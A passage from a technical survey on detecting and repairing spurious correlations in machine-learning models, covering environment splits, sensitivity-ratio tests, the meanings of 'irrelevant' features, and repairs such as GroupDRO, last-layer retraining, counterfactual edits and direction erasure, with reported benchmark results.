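- For each unstable feature X_s, some split makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) clearly smaller than H(Y | X_s). This means that the feature's relation to the label must differ between the parts.

Side information can't be the label itself or a direct cause or effect of it. In a test on satellite data, ZIN learned from records outside Africa to identify land cover such as grassland, and then classified African land. It scored 66.1 per cent with location as side information and 62.5 per cent with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the fact that climate itself predicts land cover.

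They also trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the irrelevant feature. ZIN received other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not the gender labels. Its accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6 per cent with one attribute, 63.5 with four and 67.3 with seven. Plain training scored 47.6, and IRM with the gender labels scored 75.0. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which probably breaks the first condition because smiling lifts the cheeks. Checking that condition properly requires knowing the stable features, which the method is meant to find, so choosing side information still requires knowledge of how the data arose.

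Interventions provide stronger evidence where they are possible. To learn whether a feature causes the label, an experimenter has to change the feature in the world and see whether the correct answer changes, whereas the edits in the previous section tested whether the model's answer changes. Often a thought experiment is enough. For example, moving a metal marker on an X-ray plate can't cause pneumonia. For less obvious features, Bell and Wang point out that developers usually have only a fixed sample and can't intervene on the process that produced it.

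Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant involves judgement even when researchers have an explicit procedure. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for criteria that predict which texts people prefer, such as which stories readers vote for. They use three checks to decide whether a criterion reflects quality or is spurious. The first is for signals from outside the text, such as the time of posting. The second is for criteria that correlate with others, as first-person language may with a popular genre. In the third, a language model judges whether the criterion is a valuable quality at all, which no correlation could establish.

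### How much the environments must differ

Splitting the data helps only if the unstable features behave differently in different parts. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much difference is enough in an idealised setting. Inputs have d dimensions, of which k are stable. The stable part has the same distribution everywhere and a fixed linear relation to the label. The unstable part in environment e is

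X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

where μ_e holds one number for each unstable dimension. If μ_e is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable part. It is almost always identifiable if the differences between the μ_e cover every unstable direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. With 20 dimensions, four of them stable, that means 17 environments. Fewer can suffice if the unstable features vary in a simpler way.

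The amount of data needed in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures the largest difference between environments in the average value of an unstable feature, with the stable features held fixed. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. This result assumes Gaussian data and enough variation in every unstable direction. Even then, Zhou and colleagues show that there may be enough data but no fast way to find the answer, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume.

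The digit example shows why γ is squared. Colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level requires about 200 images from each environment. If the rates were 84 and 86 per cent, it would require about 5,000 from each, because a difference one-fifth as large needs a sample about 25 times as large.

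In simulations, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of truly stable features that a method picked out. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share from 20 to 100 per cent, while raising the sample from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70 to 100 per cent. They advise developers to compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, find the range of each feature's correlations, and take the median of those ranges. If the median is small, new and more varied environments should help more than extra examples from similar ones. The median will also be small when only a few features are unstable, however much those few vary, so the largest ranges are also worth checking.

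A feature can also look stable across the available environments and still fail elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 patients differed in posture from other patients in both of their X-ray datasets, so comparing the two datasets could have made posture look like a stable sign of disease.

### The sensitivity-ratio test

IRM and ZIN train a new model. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for a model that someone has already trained, called the normalised sensitivity ratio. It works as follows:

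1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each other environment e, replace feature j in every example with a value drawn at random from the reference environment.
3. Measure the average size of the change in the model's output, C_j(e).
4. Compute the ratio of the variance of these changes to their squared mean:

NSR_j = Var_e[C_j(e)] / (Mean_e[C_j(e)])²

Suppose replacing the brightness of an X-ray changes a model's output by 1, 2 and 3 points at three hospitals. The mean change is 2 and the sample variance is 1, so the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is 0.25. If replacing a measure of lung opacity changes the output by 2 points at all three hospitals, the ratio is zero. The test would classify brightness as spurious and opacity as causal.

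Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio separates the two kinds of feature perfectly for a linear model, under strict assumptions. The proof requires at least three environments, including the reference, and causal features must have the same distribution in all of them, while spurious features must shift by unequal distances from the reference. If one hospital's scanner is brighter than the reference by some amount and another's is darker by the same amount, the ratio is zero and the test misses the problem. IRM would detect that case, but only the ratio detects some others. Small shifts are also easy to miss, because halving a shift that is already near zero reduces the ratio to about a sixteenth of its value.

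The main limitation is that for a linear model the ratio doesn't involve the label. The feature's weight cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between environments. The test therefore detects marginal shifts but not conditional ones. It couldn't break the tie in the digit example, even with more environments, because each shape and each colour makes up half of the images in every environment. It can also flag a legitimate feature. If one hospital has much older patients, age will get a high ratio even if its effect on disease is the same at every hospital.

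The results on real data are weak. For bicycle hire, Vlontzos and colleagues used domain knowledge to classify eight of 12 features as causal. On average, 75 per cent of the seven features that the best versions of the test ranked as most likely to be causal were on that list, compared with 67 per cent for random picks. Temperature was on the list, although it shifted by 6 to 9 °C between the environments, which breaks the assumption that causal features keep the same distribution. On wine quality, the versions scored from 50 to 57 per cent, compared with an average of 55 per cent for random picks. The ratio may suit faults such as scanner offsets, where a developer already has reason to think that the real causes are stable.

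### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

These methods mostly look for features that are causal or stable, and treat others as irrelevant. People also call a feature irrelevant because it isn't part of the intended task or because using it would be unfair. A hospital's marker on an X-ray is irrelevant by all four criteria, though other cases are less clear. The marker doesn't cause pneumonia, its relation to pneumonia changes between hospitals, radiologists don't mean it to count, and relying on it could harm patients.

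| Feature and task | Cause of the answer? | Stable across settings? | Part of the intended task? | Fair to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker, to detect pneumonia | No | No | No | No |
| Brightness of the night, to predict tides | No | Yes | Yes, if only the forecast matters | Yes |
| Climate, to identify land cover | Yes | Not always | Usually | Yes |
| Habitat, to identify a bird | No | Mostly | Depends on the question | Yes |
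| Age or sex, to diagnose a disease | Often | Varies | Depends on the model's role | Disputed |

In Bell and Wang's tide example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but the correlation between them is stable, so a forecaster could use it even though statisticians would call it spurious. A causal feature, on the other hand, can make a model less reliable in a new place. Climate affects what grows in a region, but in earlier results that Lin and colleagues quote from another paper, adding climate to the inputs of a land-cover model trained in the standard way raised accuracy from 75.9 to 76.6 per cent on familiar regions and lowered it from 58.3 to 54.8 per cent in Africa.

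Whether habitat is irrelevant depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the background is spurious when classifying birds by their own characteristics, but relevant when classifying them by where they live, in which case the bird's appearance is spurious. The photographs and labels could be the same in both tasks. A model that uses habitat might suit a ranger counting the common species in a reserve, but not one looking for species outside their usual range, because habitat is misleading in exactly those cases.

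Age and sex raise a similar question in medicine. A doctor estimating the chance of disease should usually consider age, because many diseases become more common as people get older. But a model meant to report what an X-ray shows should describe the same shadow the same way at any age. Suppose a patient's age doubles the odds of a disease. If the model has already doubled them and the doctor, not knowing this, doubles them again, the final odds will be twice what they should be. Breast cancer is rare in men, so sex is a very good predictor of it, but a model that relies on sex when it reads a scan could miss the men who have the disease.

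### Whether to keep context that usually helps

One reason to let a model use context is that context carries real information. If most water birds are on water, a model that ignores the water will make more mistakes on blurry photographs. However, the errors from using context are concentrated on the birds, patients or writers that don't fit the usual pattern.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* gives a condition under which dropping the feature is always right. Let h be the model's prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over the spurious feature while the core features stay fixed. If, in deployment, the spurious feature adds no information about y beyond the core features, then

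E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the extra error from relying on the feature, and it can't be negative. If the feature still carries some information, the right-hand side gains another term, −2 E[Cov(h, y | core)]. This term is negative when the feature still shifts the model's predictions in the right direction on average, and if it outweighs the extra error, relying on the feature lowers the total error. The argument for keeping context therefore holds only while the context stays informative.

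Removing a feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with two core features and one training example. The true answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. In the only training example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

A model with only the core features learns nothing about z₂, because the smallest weights that fit the training example give the prediction 2z₁. If the model can also use s, it can fit the example with smaller weights by predicting z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. Using s therefore gives z₂ an effective weight of α. This weight is exactly right if α is 2, so removing s makes the model worse, but if α is −2, the weight is worse than ignoring z₂. A developer can't tell from the training example which case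 applies, because z₂ doesn't vary there.

Khani and Liang found the same pattern in CelebA. They trained small networks on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with or without a label for earrings as an extra input. The photographs still showed the earrings, so leaving out the label removed only a convenient version of the feature. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs.

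| Person wears | Share of people | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings label lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy by 26 points for people who wore earrings without lipstick. In this test, 68 per cent of people wore either both earrings and lipstick or neither. According to the group figures, removing the label lowers accuracy for those people by about 5 points on average and raises it for the others by about 8. So the label improves overall accuracy only while the first group makes up more than about 60 per cent of people. A developer who expects that share to fall below 60 per cent should drop the label, even if overall accuracy is all that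 matters.

Better training can also reduce the loss of accuracy from removing a feature. In a test with pairs of digits, the loss fell as the number of labelled examples grew. In CelebA, Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings label to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new model on them without the earrings label. The new model's accuracy was 83.2 per cent overall and 58.7 per cent for people with earrings only, so nearly all of the apparent trade-off disappeared.

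The harm from removing a feature can be hard to measure. Khani and Liang removed identity words such as "gay" from the inputs of a model that detects toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. On comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments but fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Some of that fall is a real loss, because whether a comment is an insult can depend on which group it names. But some of it may come from the labels. Annotators had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic, so a model that classifies them as harmless is scored as wrong even though it may be right.

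### Writing the decision down before testing

A developer should therefore write down, before running a test, which changes to an input ought to leave the answer the same. After the results are in, it is tempting to call a feature legitimate because removing it would be expensive, or irrelevant because removing it improved the score. The record should also name who decided and state the range of use, since the same feature can be relevant for one use and irrelevant for another. Here is an invented record for a model that reports signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults at four hospitals:

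| Change | Should the report change? | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one hospital's marker with another's | No | The marker says nothing about the lungs | Head of radiology |
| Change the patient's recorded age from 40 to 80 | No | The doctor takes age into account afterwards | Radiologists and ward doctors |
| Change from a standing to a lying position | No, if the lungs are equally visible | Sicker patients more often lie down, but posture is not a sign on the X-ray | Head of radiology |
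| Remove the cloudy area from one lung | Yes | This is the sign the model should report | Head of radiology |

Each "no" describes a counterfactual edit to try, and a large change in the model's output after that edit counts as a fault. The "yes" is also needed, because a model that ignored everything would pass the tests in all the other rows. If the hospitals later want the model to estimate the chance of pneumonia instead of describing the image, the answer for age may change, and the people who decided it should review it.

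The developer will discover some features only after testing has begun, as Zech and colleagues did with the inverted colours of the emergency-department X-rays. The developer can add a row for each one before editing it, with the date and the evidence that raised the suspicion. If the people responsible can't agree on whether a feature is irrelevant, the developer can still measure how much the model uses it, but should report the result as a dependence, not yet as a fault.

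## Choosing a repair that fits the diagnosis

Once a developer has shown that a model uses a feature and decided that it shouldn't, the right repair depends on why the model relies on it. Perhaps too few training examples contradict the shortcut, or the network's last layer gives it too much weight. In the worst case, the network never learned the relevant feature.

| What the diagnosis found | Repair to try first | What it needs |
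|---|---|---|
| Few training cases conflict with the shortcut | Collect more, or rebalance the existing ones | A way to recognise conflicting cases |
| Some combinations of label and shortcut are rare, but none is missing | GroupDRO | Shortcut labels for the training data |
| The network represents the relevant feature, but its last layer relies on the shortcut | Retrain the last layer | A small balanced dataset |
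| An editor can change the shortcut and leave the rest alone | Train on edited copies | Checked edits |
| The shortcut matches a direction in the network's internal features | Clip or erase the direction | A direction that carries little else |
| The network doesn't represent the relevant feature | Retrain the whole network on balanced or edited data | More data and computing time |

### Rebalancing and weighting the worst group

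The most direct repair is to collect more cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. If that is too expensive, a developer can rebalance the existing data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the four combinations of bird and background in the Waterbirds training set as 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance classes, which work equally well for groups like these:

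- *Subsetting* discards images until all groups are the same size. Waterbirds would shrink from 4,795 images to 224.
- *Upsampling* draws from every group equally often, so images from small groups come up again and again.
- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on images from small groups. An image from the smallest group would count about 62 times as much as one from the largest.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average. Both keep all the data, but a large network may memorise the 56 images that are repeated or given more weight.

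GroupDRO adjusts the weights during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the method gives each group a weight. After every training step, it multiplies each weight by exp(η L_g), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, then with η at 0.1 the weight of the worse group rises to 0.525 after one step, and to 0.88 after 20 steps if the losses stay the same.

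Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 pictures with four artificial shortcuts, each of which agreed with the label in 95 per cent of pictures. The expected number of training pictures in which all four conflict with the label is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. GroupDRO, a reweighting method, reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4 per cent, while training on edits of all four shortcuts reached 70.9 per cent.

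GroupDRO also needs someone to label the shortcut in every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one model, then training another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. But someone may still have to identify the shortcut so that the developer can choose good settings, such as how much extra weight to give. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1 per cent when group labels in the validation data guided the choice of settings, and 40.6 per cent without them.

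### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), changes only the last layer's weights, which turn internal features into class scores. A developer trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. In this dataset a water background no longer predicts a water bird, so giving the background a large weight does little to improve the fit. Fitting the new layer takes minutes.

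Earlier research had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when those data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, retraining gave no improvement when the held-out data had exactly the same group balance as the training data, so the benefit comes mainly from better balance. The experiments didn't support the team's initial suspicion that the held-out images helped because the network hadn't already fitted them.

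Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) approximates that balance without group labels. It gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

β_y exp(−γ p̂_i)

where p̂_i is the original model's probability for the correct answer, β_y corrects for the size of the class and γ controls the strength. With γ at 4, an example to which the model gave a probability of 5 per cent gets about 37 times the weight of one at 95 per cent. Many of these low-probability examples will conflict with a strong shortcut, but some will just have wrong labels, and AFR gives those extra weight too.

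### Testing whether the frozen network contains the relevant feature

A new last layer can only use what the rest of the network has already extracted. Kirichenko and colleagues use a simple test to find out whether this includes the relevant feature:

1. Pass a balanced held-out dataset through the frozen network and record the internal features.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the correct label from these features.
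3. Measure its worst-group accuracy on new balanced data.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy of a network trained and tested on data without the shortcut.

If the two accuracies are close, the problem was in the last layer. If the logistic regression does much worse, the developer needs to retrain more of the network. The first three steps are the same as in DFR, so a good result also gives the developer the repaired model.

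Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder picture determined the label, but the digit always agreed with the label in training. The networks misclassified every image in the worst group, where the two halves conflicted. But logistic regression on their internal features still recovered the label well when the harder pictures were other digits or clothes. It failed when they were photographs of cars and trucks, but worked on those too when the top digit agreed with the label in 99 per cent of the training images instead of all of them.

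A quicker check is to remove the shortcut from the test images. A network trained on Waterbirds images with no conflicting cases had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images and 94 per cent when the birds were on plain grey, so it had clearly learned to recognise the birds. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may use the blank area as evidence for one of the classes. If the shortcut is a 0 or a 1 in the top half of the image, for example, a blank top half looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels.

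Alavi's experiments show how much the outcome can vary. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two networks, both retrained on edited images without using group labels.

| | Bird photographs, pretrained network | Cats and dogs, network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shortcuts | 2 | 4 |
| Plain training | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| New last layer only | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole network retrained | 98.2% | 71.3% |

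Replacing the last layer achieved most of the possible gain for the birds but little for the cats and dogs, and Alavi concludes that the network had never represented the cats and dogs properly. With the new last layer, it scored 19.0 per cent, whereas guessing would score about 50 per cent in every group, so it was still relying on the shortcuts. Retraining the whole network brought accuracy close to about 73 per cent, the highest possible from the animals alone in these small pictures.

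The two experiments differ in images and number of shortcuts as well as in pretraining, so they don't show that pretraining alone made the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks for the two-part images had no pretraining either, yet most of them contained the relevant feature. Running the test is safer than guessing from how a network was trained.

Another option falls between replacing one layer and retraining them all. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can extract a relevant feature in an early layer and discard it later. They fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

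### Training on edited inputs

Training on counterfactual edits breaks the link between shortcut and label by changing the inputs. In Alavi's version, every training image gets a new, randomly chosen value of the shortcut and keeps its label. A bird might appear in front of land or water with equal probability. The training loss is

cross-entropy + μ · D(f(x), f(Tx))

where Tx is the edited copy of x, f gives the model's predicted probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises the model when an edit changes its prediction, and μ sets the size of the penalty.

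How well this works depends mostly on how good the edits are. The table compares worst-group accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50. "Exact edits" swap the same components used to assemble the test images, so they show the accuracy possible with a nearly perfect editor.

| Method | Birds with a watermark | Waterbirds | Cars in city or country | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
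| Exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available |
| Generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| GroupDRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

Generated edits did worse than both methods that use group labels, largely because so many of the edits left the background unchanged. They failed completely on CelebA, where the shortcut was gender. Alavi used other AI models to audit the accepted edits as a human would, and in one run this audit removed the edit that changed gender directly. Gender is easy to label but hard to edit without altering much else in a face, so GroupDRO or DFR is a better repair for this shortcut.

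Edits that change the correct answer can undo the repair. Alavi trained a model on background edits alone and deliberately pasted the wrong type of bird into 5 per cent of the edited images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. A penalty on changed predictions makes faulty edits more harmful because it trains the model to give the same answer for two different kinds of bird. In a test with 10 per cent faulty edits, accuracy was 85.9 per cent with the penalty and 96.9 per cent without it.

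Generated images can work better when the developer already knows what to change. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the object and paints new backgrounds around it. The method first trains the network to produce similar internal features for every version of the same object, then applies GroupDRO. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.7 per cent on MetaShift, though results varied between runs with the quality of the generated images. Unlike Alavi's procedure, it targeted the background from the start and used group labels, so better images alone don't explain its higher score.

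Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, measured how much the diagnosis contributes to the repair. They asked ChatGPT for unusual backgrounds for each ImageNet class and used CLIP to find which best matched the pictures a model got wrong. They then generated pictures of the class on those backgrounds and retrained the model's last layer with them added. For comparison, they did the same with pictures generated from the class name alone. Retraining with the diagnosed backgrounds corrected 27.2 per cent of a ResNet-50's held-out errors, compared with 10.7 per cent for the pictures generated from the class name.

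However, overall accuracy rose only from 76.3 to 76.7 per cent. Correcting 27.2 per cent of all errors would have added about 6.4 points. If the network corrected errors at that rate on the ordinary test, it must also have started to misclassify pictures it had previously got right, amounting to about 6 per cent of the test set. A repair should therefore be judged on the cases a model used to get right as well as on its old errors.

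### Clipping or erasing a direction

Some repairs need no new training. Neuhaus and colleagues had found directions in a network's internal features that correspond to irrelevant objects, such as the feeders in hummingbird photographs. Their repair, SpuFix, removes the positive contribution of these directions to the class score:

new score for class k = f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

The sum covers the directions people marked as irrelevant for class k, and α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l. If a feeder adds 3 points to the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts those 3 points. It doesn't change negative contributions or the scores of other classes.

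To repair a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with α_l over the training images of the class. They test the repair on images that show the irrelevant object without the class, such as a feeder with no bird. They measure success by the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to one of these images.

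| Network | AUC before | AUC with SpuFix | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to find the directions | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | None |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | None |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | None |

SpuFix helped most in the network where Neuhaus and colleagues had found the directions. For ConvNeXt-L, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection was associated with a much bigger improvement than SpuFix. That collection has separate classes for some of the irrelevant objects, including bird feeders, so pretraining penalizes a network for confusing them with hummingbirds. SpuFix is still worth trying on an existing model because it takes almost no effort or computation.

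Erasure is more drastic, since it removes a direction for every class. If v is a direction of length one and z is the list of internal features, the simplest version replaces z with

z − (v · z) v

so that nothing along v remains. A refined version called LEACE prevents any linear classifier from recovering the chosen feature. In *UNMASK*, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by about 15 points. Two sentences that share many words often do have related meanings, so the erased directions probably carried information that BERT needed. RoBERTa seems to have been less affected. On SNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, its accuracy fell by 2 points, compared with 18 for BERT.

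### The same repairs on two text tasks

The simple pattern tests in *UNMASK* also let researchers sort training examples into groups without hand labelling. For each confirmed pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava split the examples by label and by whether the pattern was present, then balanced the groups. They used these patterns to compare repairs on toxic comments and textual inference. The table gives BERT's results, averaged over three runs.

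| Repair | Toxic comments: worst-group accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 58.97% | 52.4% |
| Last layer retrained (DFR) | 71.84% | No gain |
| Product of experts | 65.96% | 63.84% |
| Product of experts with group weighting | 64.66% | 64.99% |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 65.41% | No gain |

On toxic comments, retraining the last layer worked best, raising worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points and lowering average accuracy by 1.6 points. The resulting worst-group accuracy is similar to the 70.1 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups. Several of the patterns were words for identity groups. BERT could evidently recognise an insult without relying on them, so only the last layer's weights needed to change.

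On natural language inference, retraining the last layer didn't improve accuracy on HANS and lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that a frozen network's last layer can't reweight grammatical patterns that are spread across three labels. To do well on HANS, a model has to distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". BERT's final features may not have preserved that difference well enough, in which case the fault would be in the representation.

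*Product of experts* changes the whole network. It first trains a small model that sees only the suspected patterns, then trains the main model on their combined prediction:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_pattern(y | x)

Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If the pattern model gives the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent, the combined loss is 0.11 and training changes the main model little. If the pattern model gives it 5 per cent, the loss is 3.0, so training pushes the main model strongly towards using other evidence. After training, the developer discards the pattern model. The group-weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points while keeping its accuracy on MNLI within 1.2 points of plain training. Its HANS score had a standard deviation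 of 4.4 points across runs, so its small lead over the unweighted version is weak evidence that the weighting helps.

RoBERTa had less room to improve on HANS because it already scored 74.5 per cent after plain training, and the same method added 4.1 points. But on toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy after plain training was 55.66 per cent, lower than BERT's, and DFR raised it to 72.12 per cent. A stronger model may therefore no longer rely on one shortcut but still need repair for another.

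### Whether diagnosis earns its cost

Finding and confirming a shortcut takes work, and a developer could put the same effort into more varied training data. The clearest evidence for diagnosis comes from a controlled experiment in *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network on small photographs in ten classes, with a faint square marker added to the corner of every car. Adding the marker to pictures of other things then changed the network's prediction 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before the network had seen any markers.

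The repair was further training on ordinary pictures with a few extra ones mixed in. About half of the extra pictures showed other objects with the marker, correctly labeled, and the rest showed cars without it. The control used the same pictures without the marker. The table shows how much each set reduced the network's sensitivity to the marker.

| Extra pictures | With the marker on other objects | Same pictures without the marker | Random pictures |
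|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 targeted pictures, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. The advantage over the matched control was 0.146, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.120 to 0.177. Adding more untargeted pictures didn't help. But Zhang and colleagues had added the marker to the pictures, so the experiment shows how much a correct diagnosis helps, not how hard it is to make one.

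Results are similar for naturally occurring shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layers of five ImageNet models on the 100 training images per class in which the irrelevant cues were weakest. This reduced the accuracy gap between images with strong and weak cues to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap.

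The evidence against this comes from Alavi, who tried to improve a model's accuracy on HANS by rewriting MNLI sentence pairs. Alavi compared several ways of selecting the useful kinds of rewriting from the 12 available.

| Training data | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 59.0% |
| All 12 kinds of rewriting | 64.7% |
| Kinds selected from the model's mistakes | 62.8% |
| Kinds selected by testing a prepared list | 62.4% |
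| Kinds selected by a trained search network | 62.3% |

The 1.9-point lead is small for a test whose results vary so much between runs, but selection clearly brought no benefit. The search based on the model's mistakes had confirmed only features of writing style, but HANS tests reliance on shared words. Using all 12 kinds avoided the risk of choosing the wrong ones.

*UNMASK* also gives reasons to be cautious about putting more work into a diagnosis. When Ravuru and Srivastava used DFR on toxic comments, the nine patterns that edits had confirmed for BERT gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.84 per cent, compared with 68.19 for a simpler list of single words that had passed the same statistical filter. With product of experts, however, an unfiltered list of single words did better than the nine confirmed patterns, at 69.34 against 65.96 per cent. Confirming the patterns with edits was the most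 laborious step, but it removed only one of the ten, and DFR scored 70.67 per cent with the full list. The gain of 1.17 points was less than the standard deviation between runs.

These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each developer could change. Fifty extra pictures split evenly among 12 suspected features would give each about four, and in the marker experiment even ten pictures had only a third of the advantage of 50. Diagnosis is therefore most useful when conflicting cases are scarce or expensive to collect, as they often are in medicine. When a program can easily produce every plausible kind of edit, and all of them preserve the correct answer, training on the whole set is a sensible first step.

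How well an edit works also depends on how many domains, such as different hospitals, the training data covers. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) compares kinds of edit in a simulated regression task. Edits that randomised only the irrelevant features greatly reduced error in new domains. Generic edits had clearly higher error until there were about 1,000 training domains. Randomising everything that differed between domains helped when there were few domains, but adding more did not reduce the error further, because some of those differences were useful for the prediction. A developer with data from three or four hospitals has far too few domains for generic edits to replace knowing which feature to change.

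## Checking that the repair did not move the problem

A repair that removes one shortcut can make a model less accurate on cases that involve another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this effect after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, and introduces the UrbanCars dataset to measure it.

Each UrbanCars picture shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and an object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time. A city car might appear in an alley next to a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road next to a cow. The background and the object vary independently within each class, so both conflict with the car in only 0.25 per cent of pictures, or about 20 of the 8,000 training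 pictures described in the 2023 supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the cases where the background and the object both conflict, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background or only the object does. The table gives these falls for a ResNet-50, in percentage points below ordinary accuracy. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst, used labels for one or both shortcuts.

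| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Fall: background conflicts | Fall: object conflicts | Fall: both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

GroupDRO nearly solved the background problem when it was given only background labels, but it more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by objects. When it was given only object labels, it did the reverse. Three other methods showed the same pattern, though it was mild for DFR, which retrains only the last layer. Yet in all eight experiments with labels for only one shortcut, accuracy rose on the pictures where both shortcuts conflicted with the correct class.

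Methods that infer the shortcut instead of using labels can also address only one of the two shortcuts. JTT, for example, depends on which examples a briefly trained first model gets wrong. After one pass through the data, the predictions of a network trained in the ordinary way matched the background 83 per cent of the time and the object 61 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. When the first model stopped after one pass, JTT reduced the fall for backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the fall for objects to 13.3. When it stopped after two, the fall was 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

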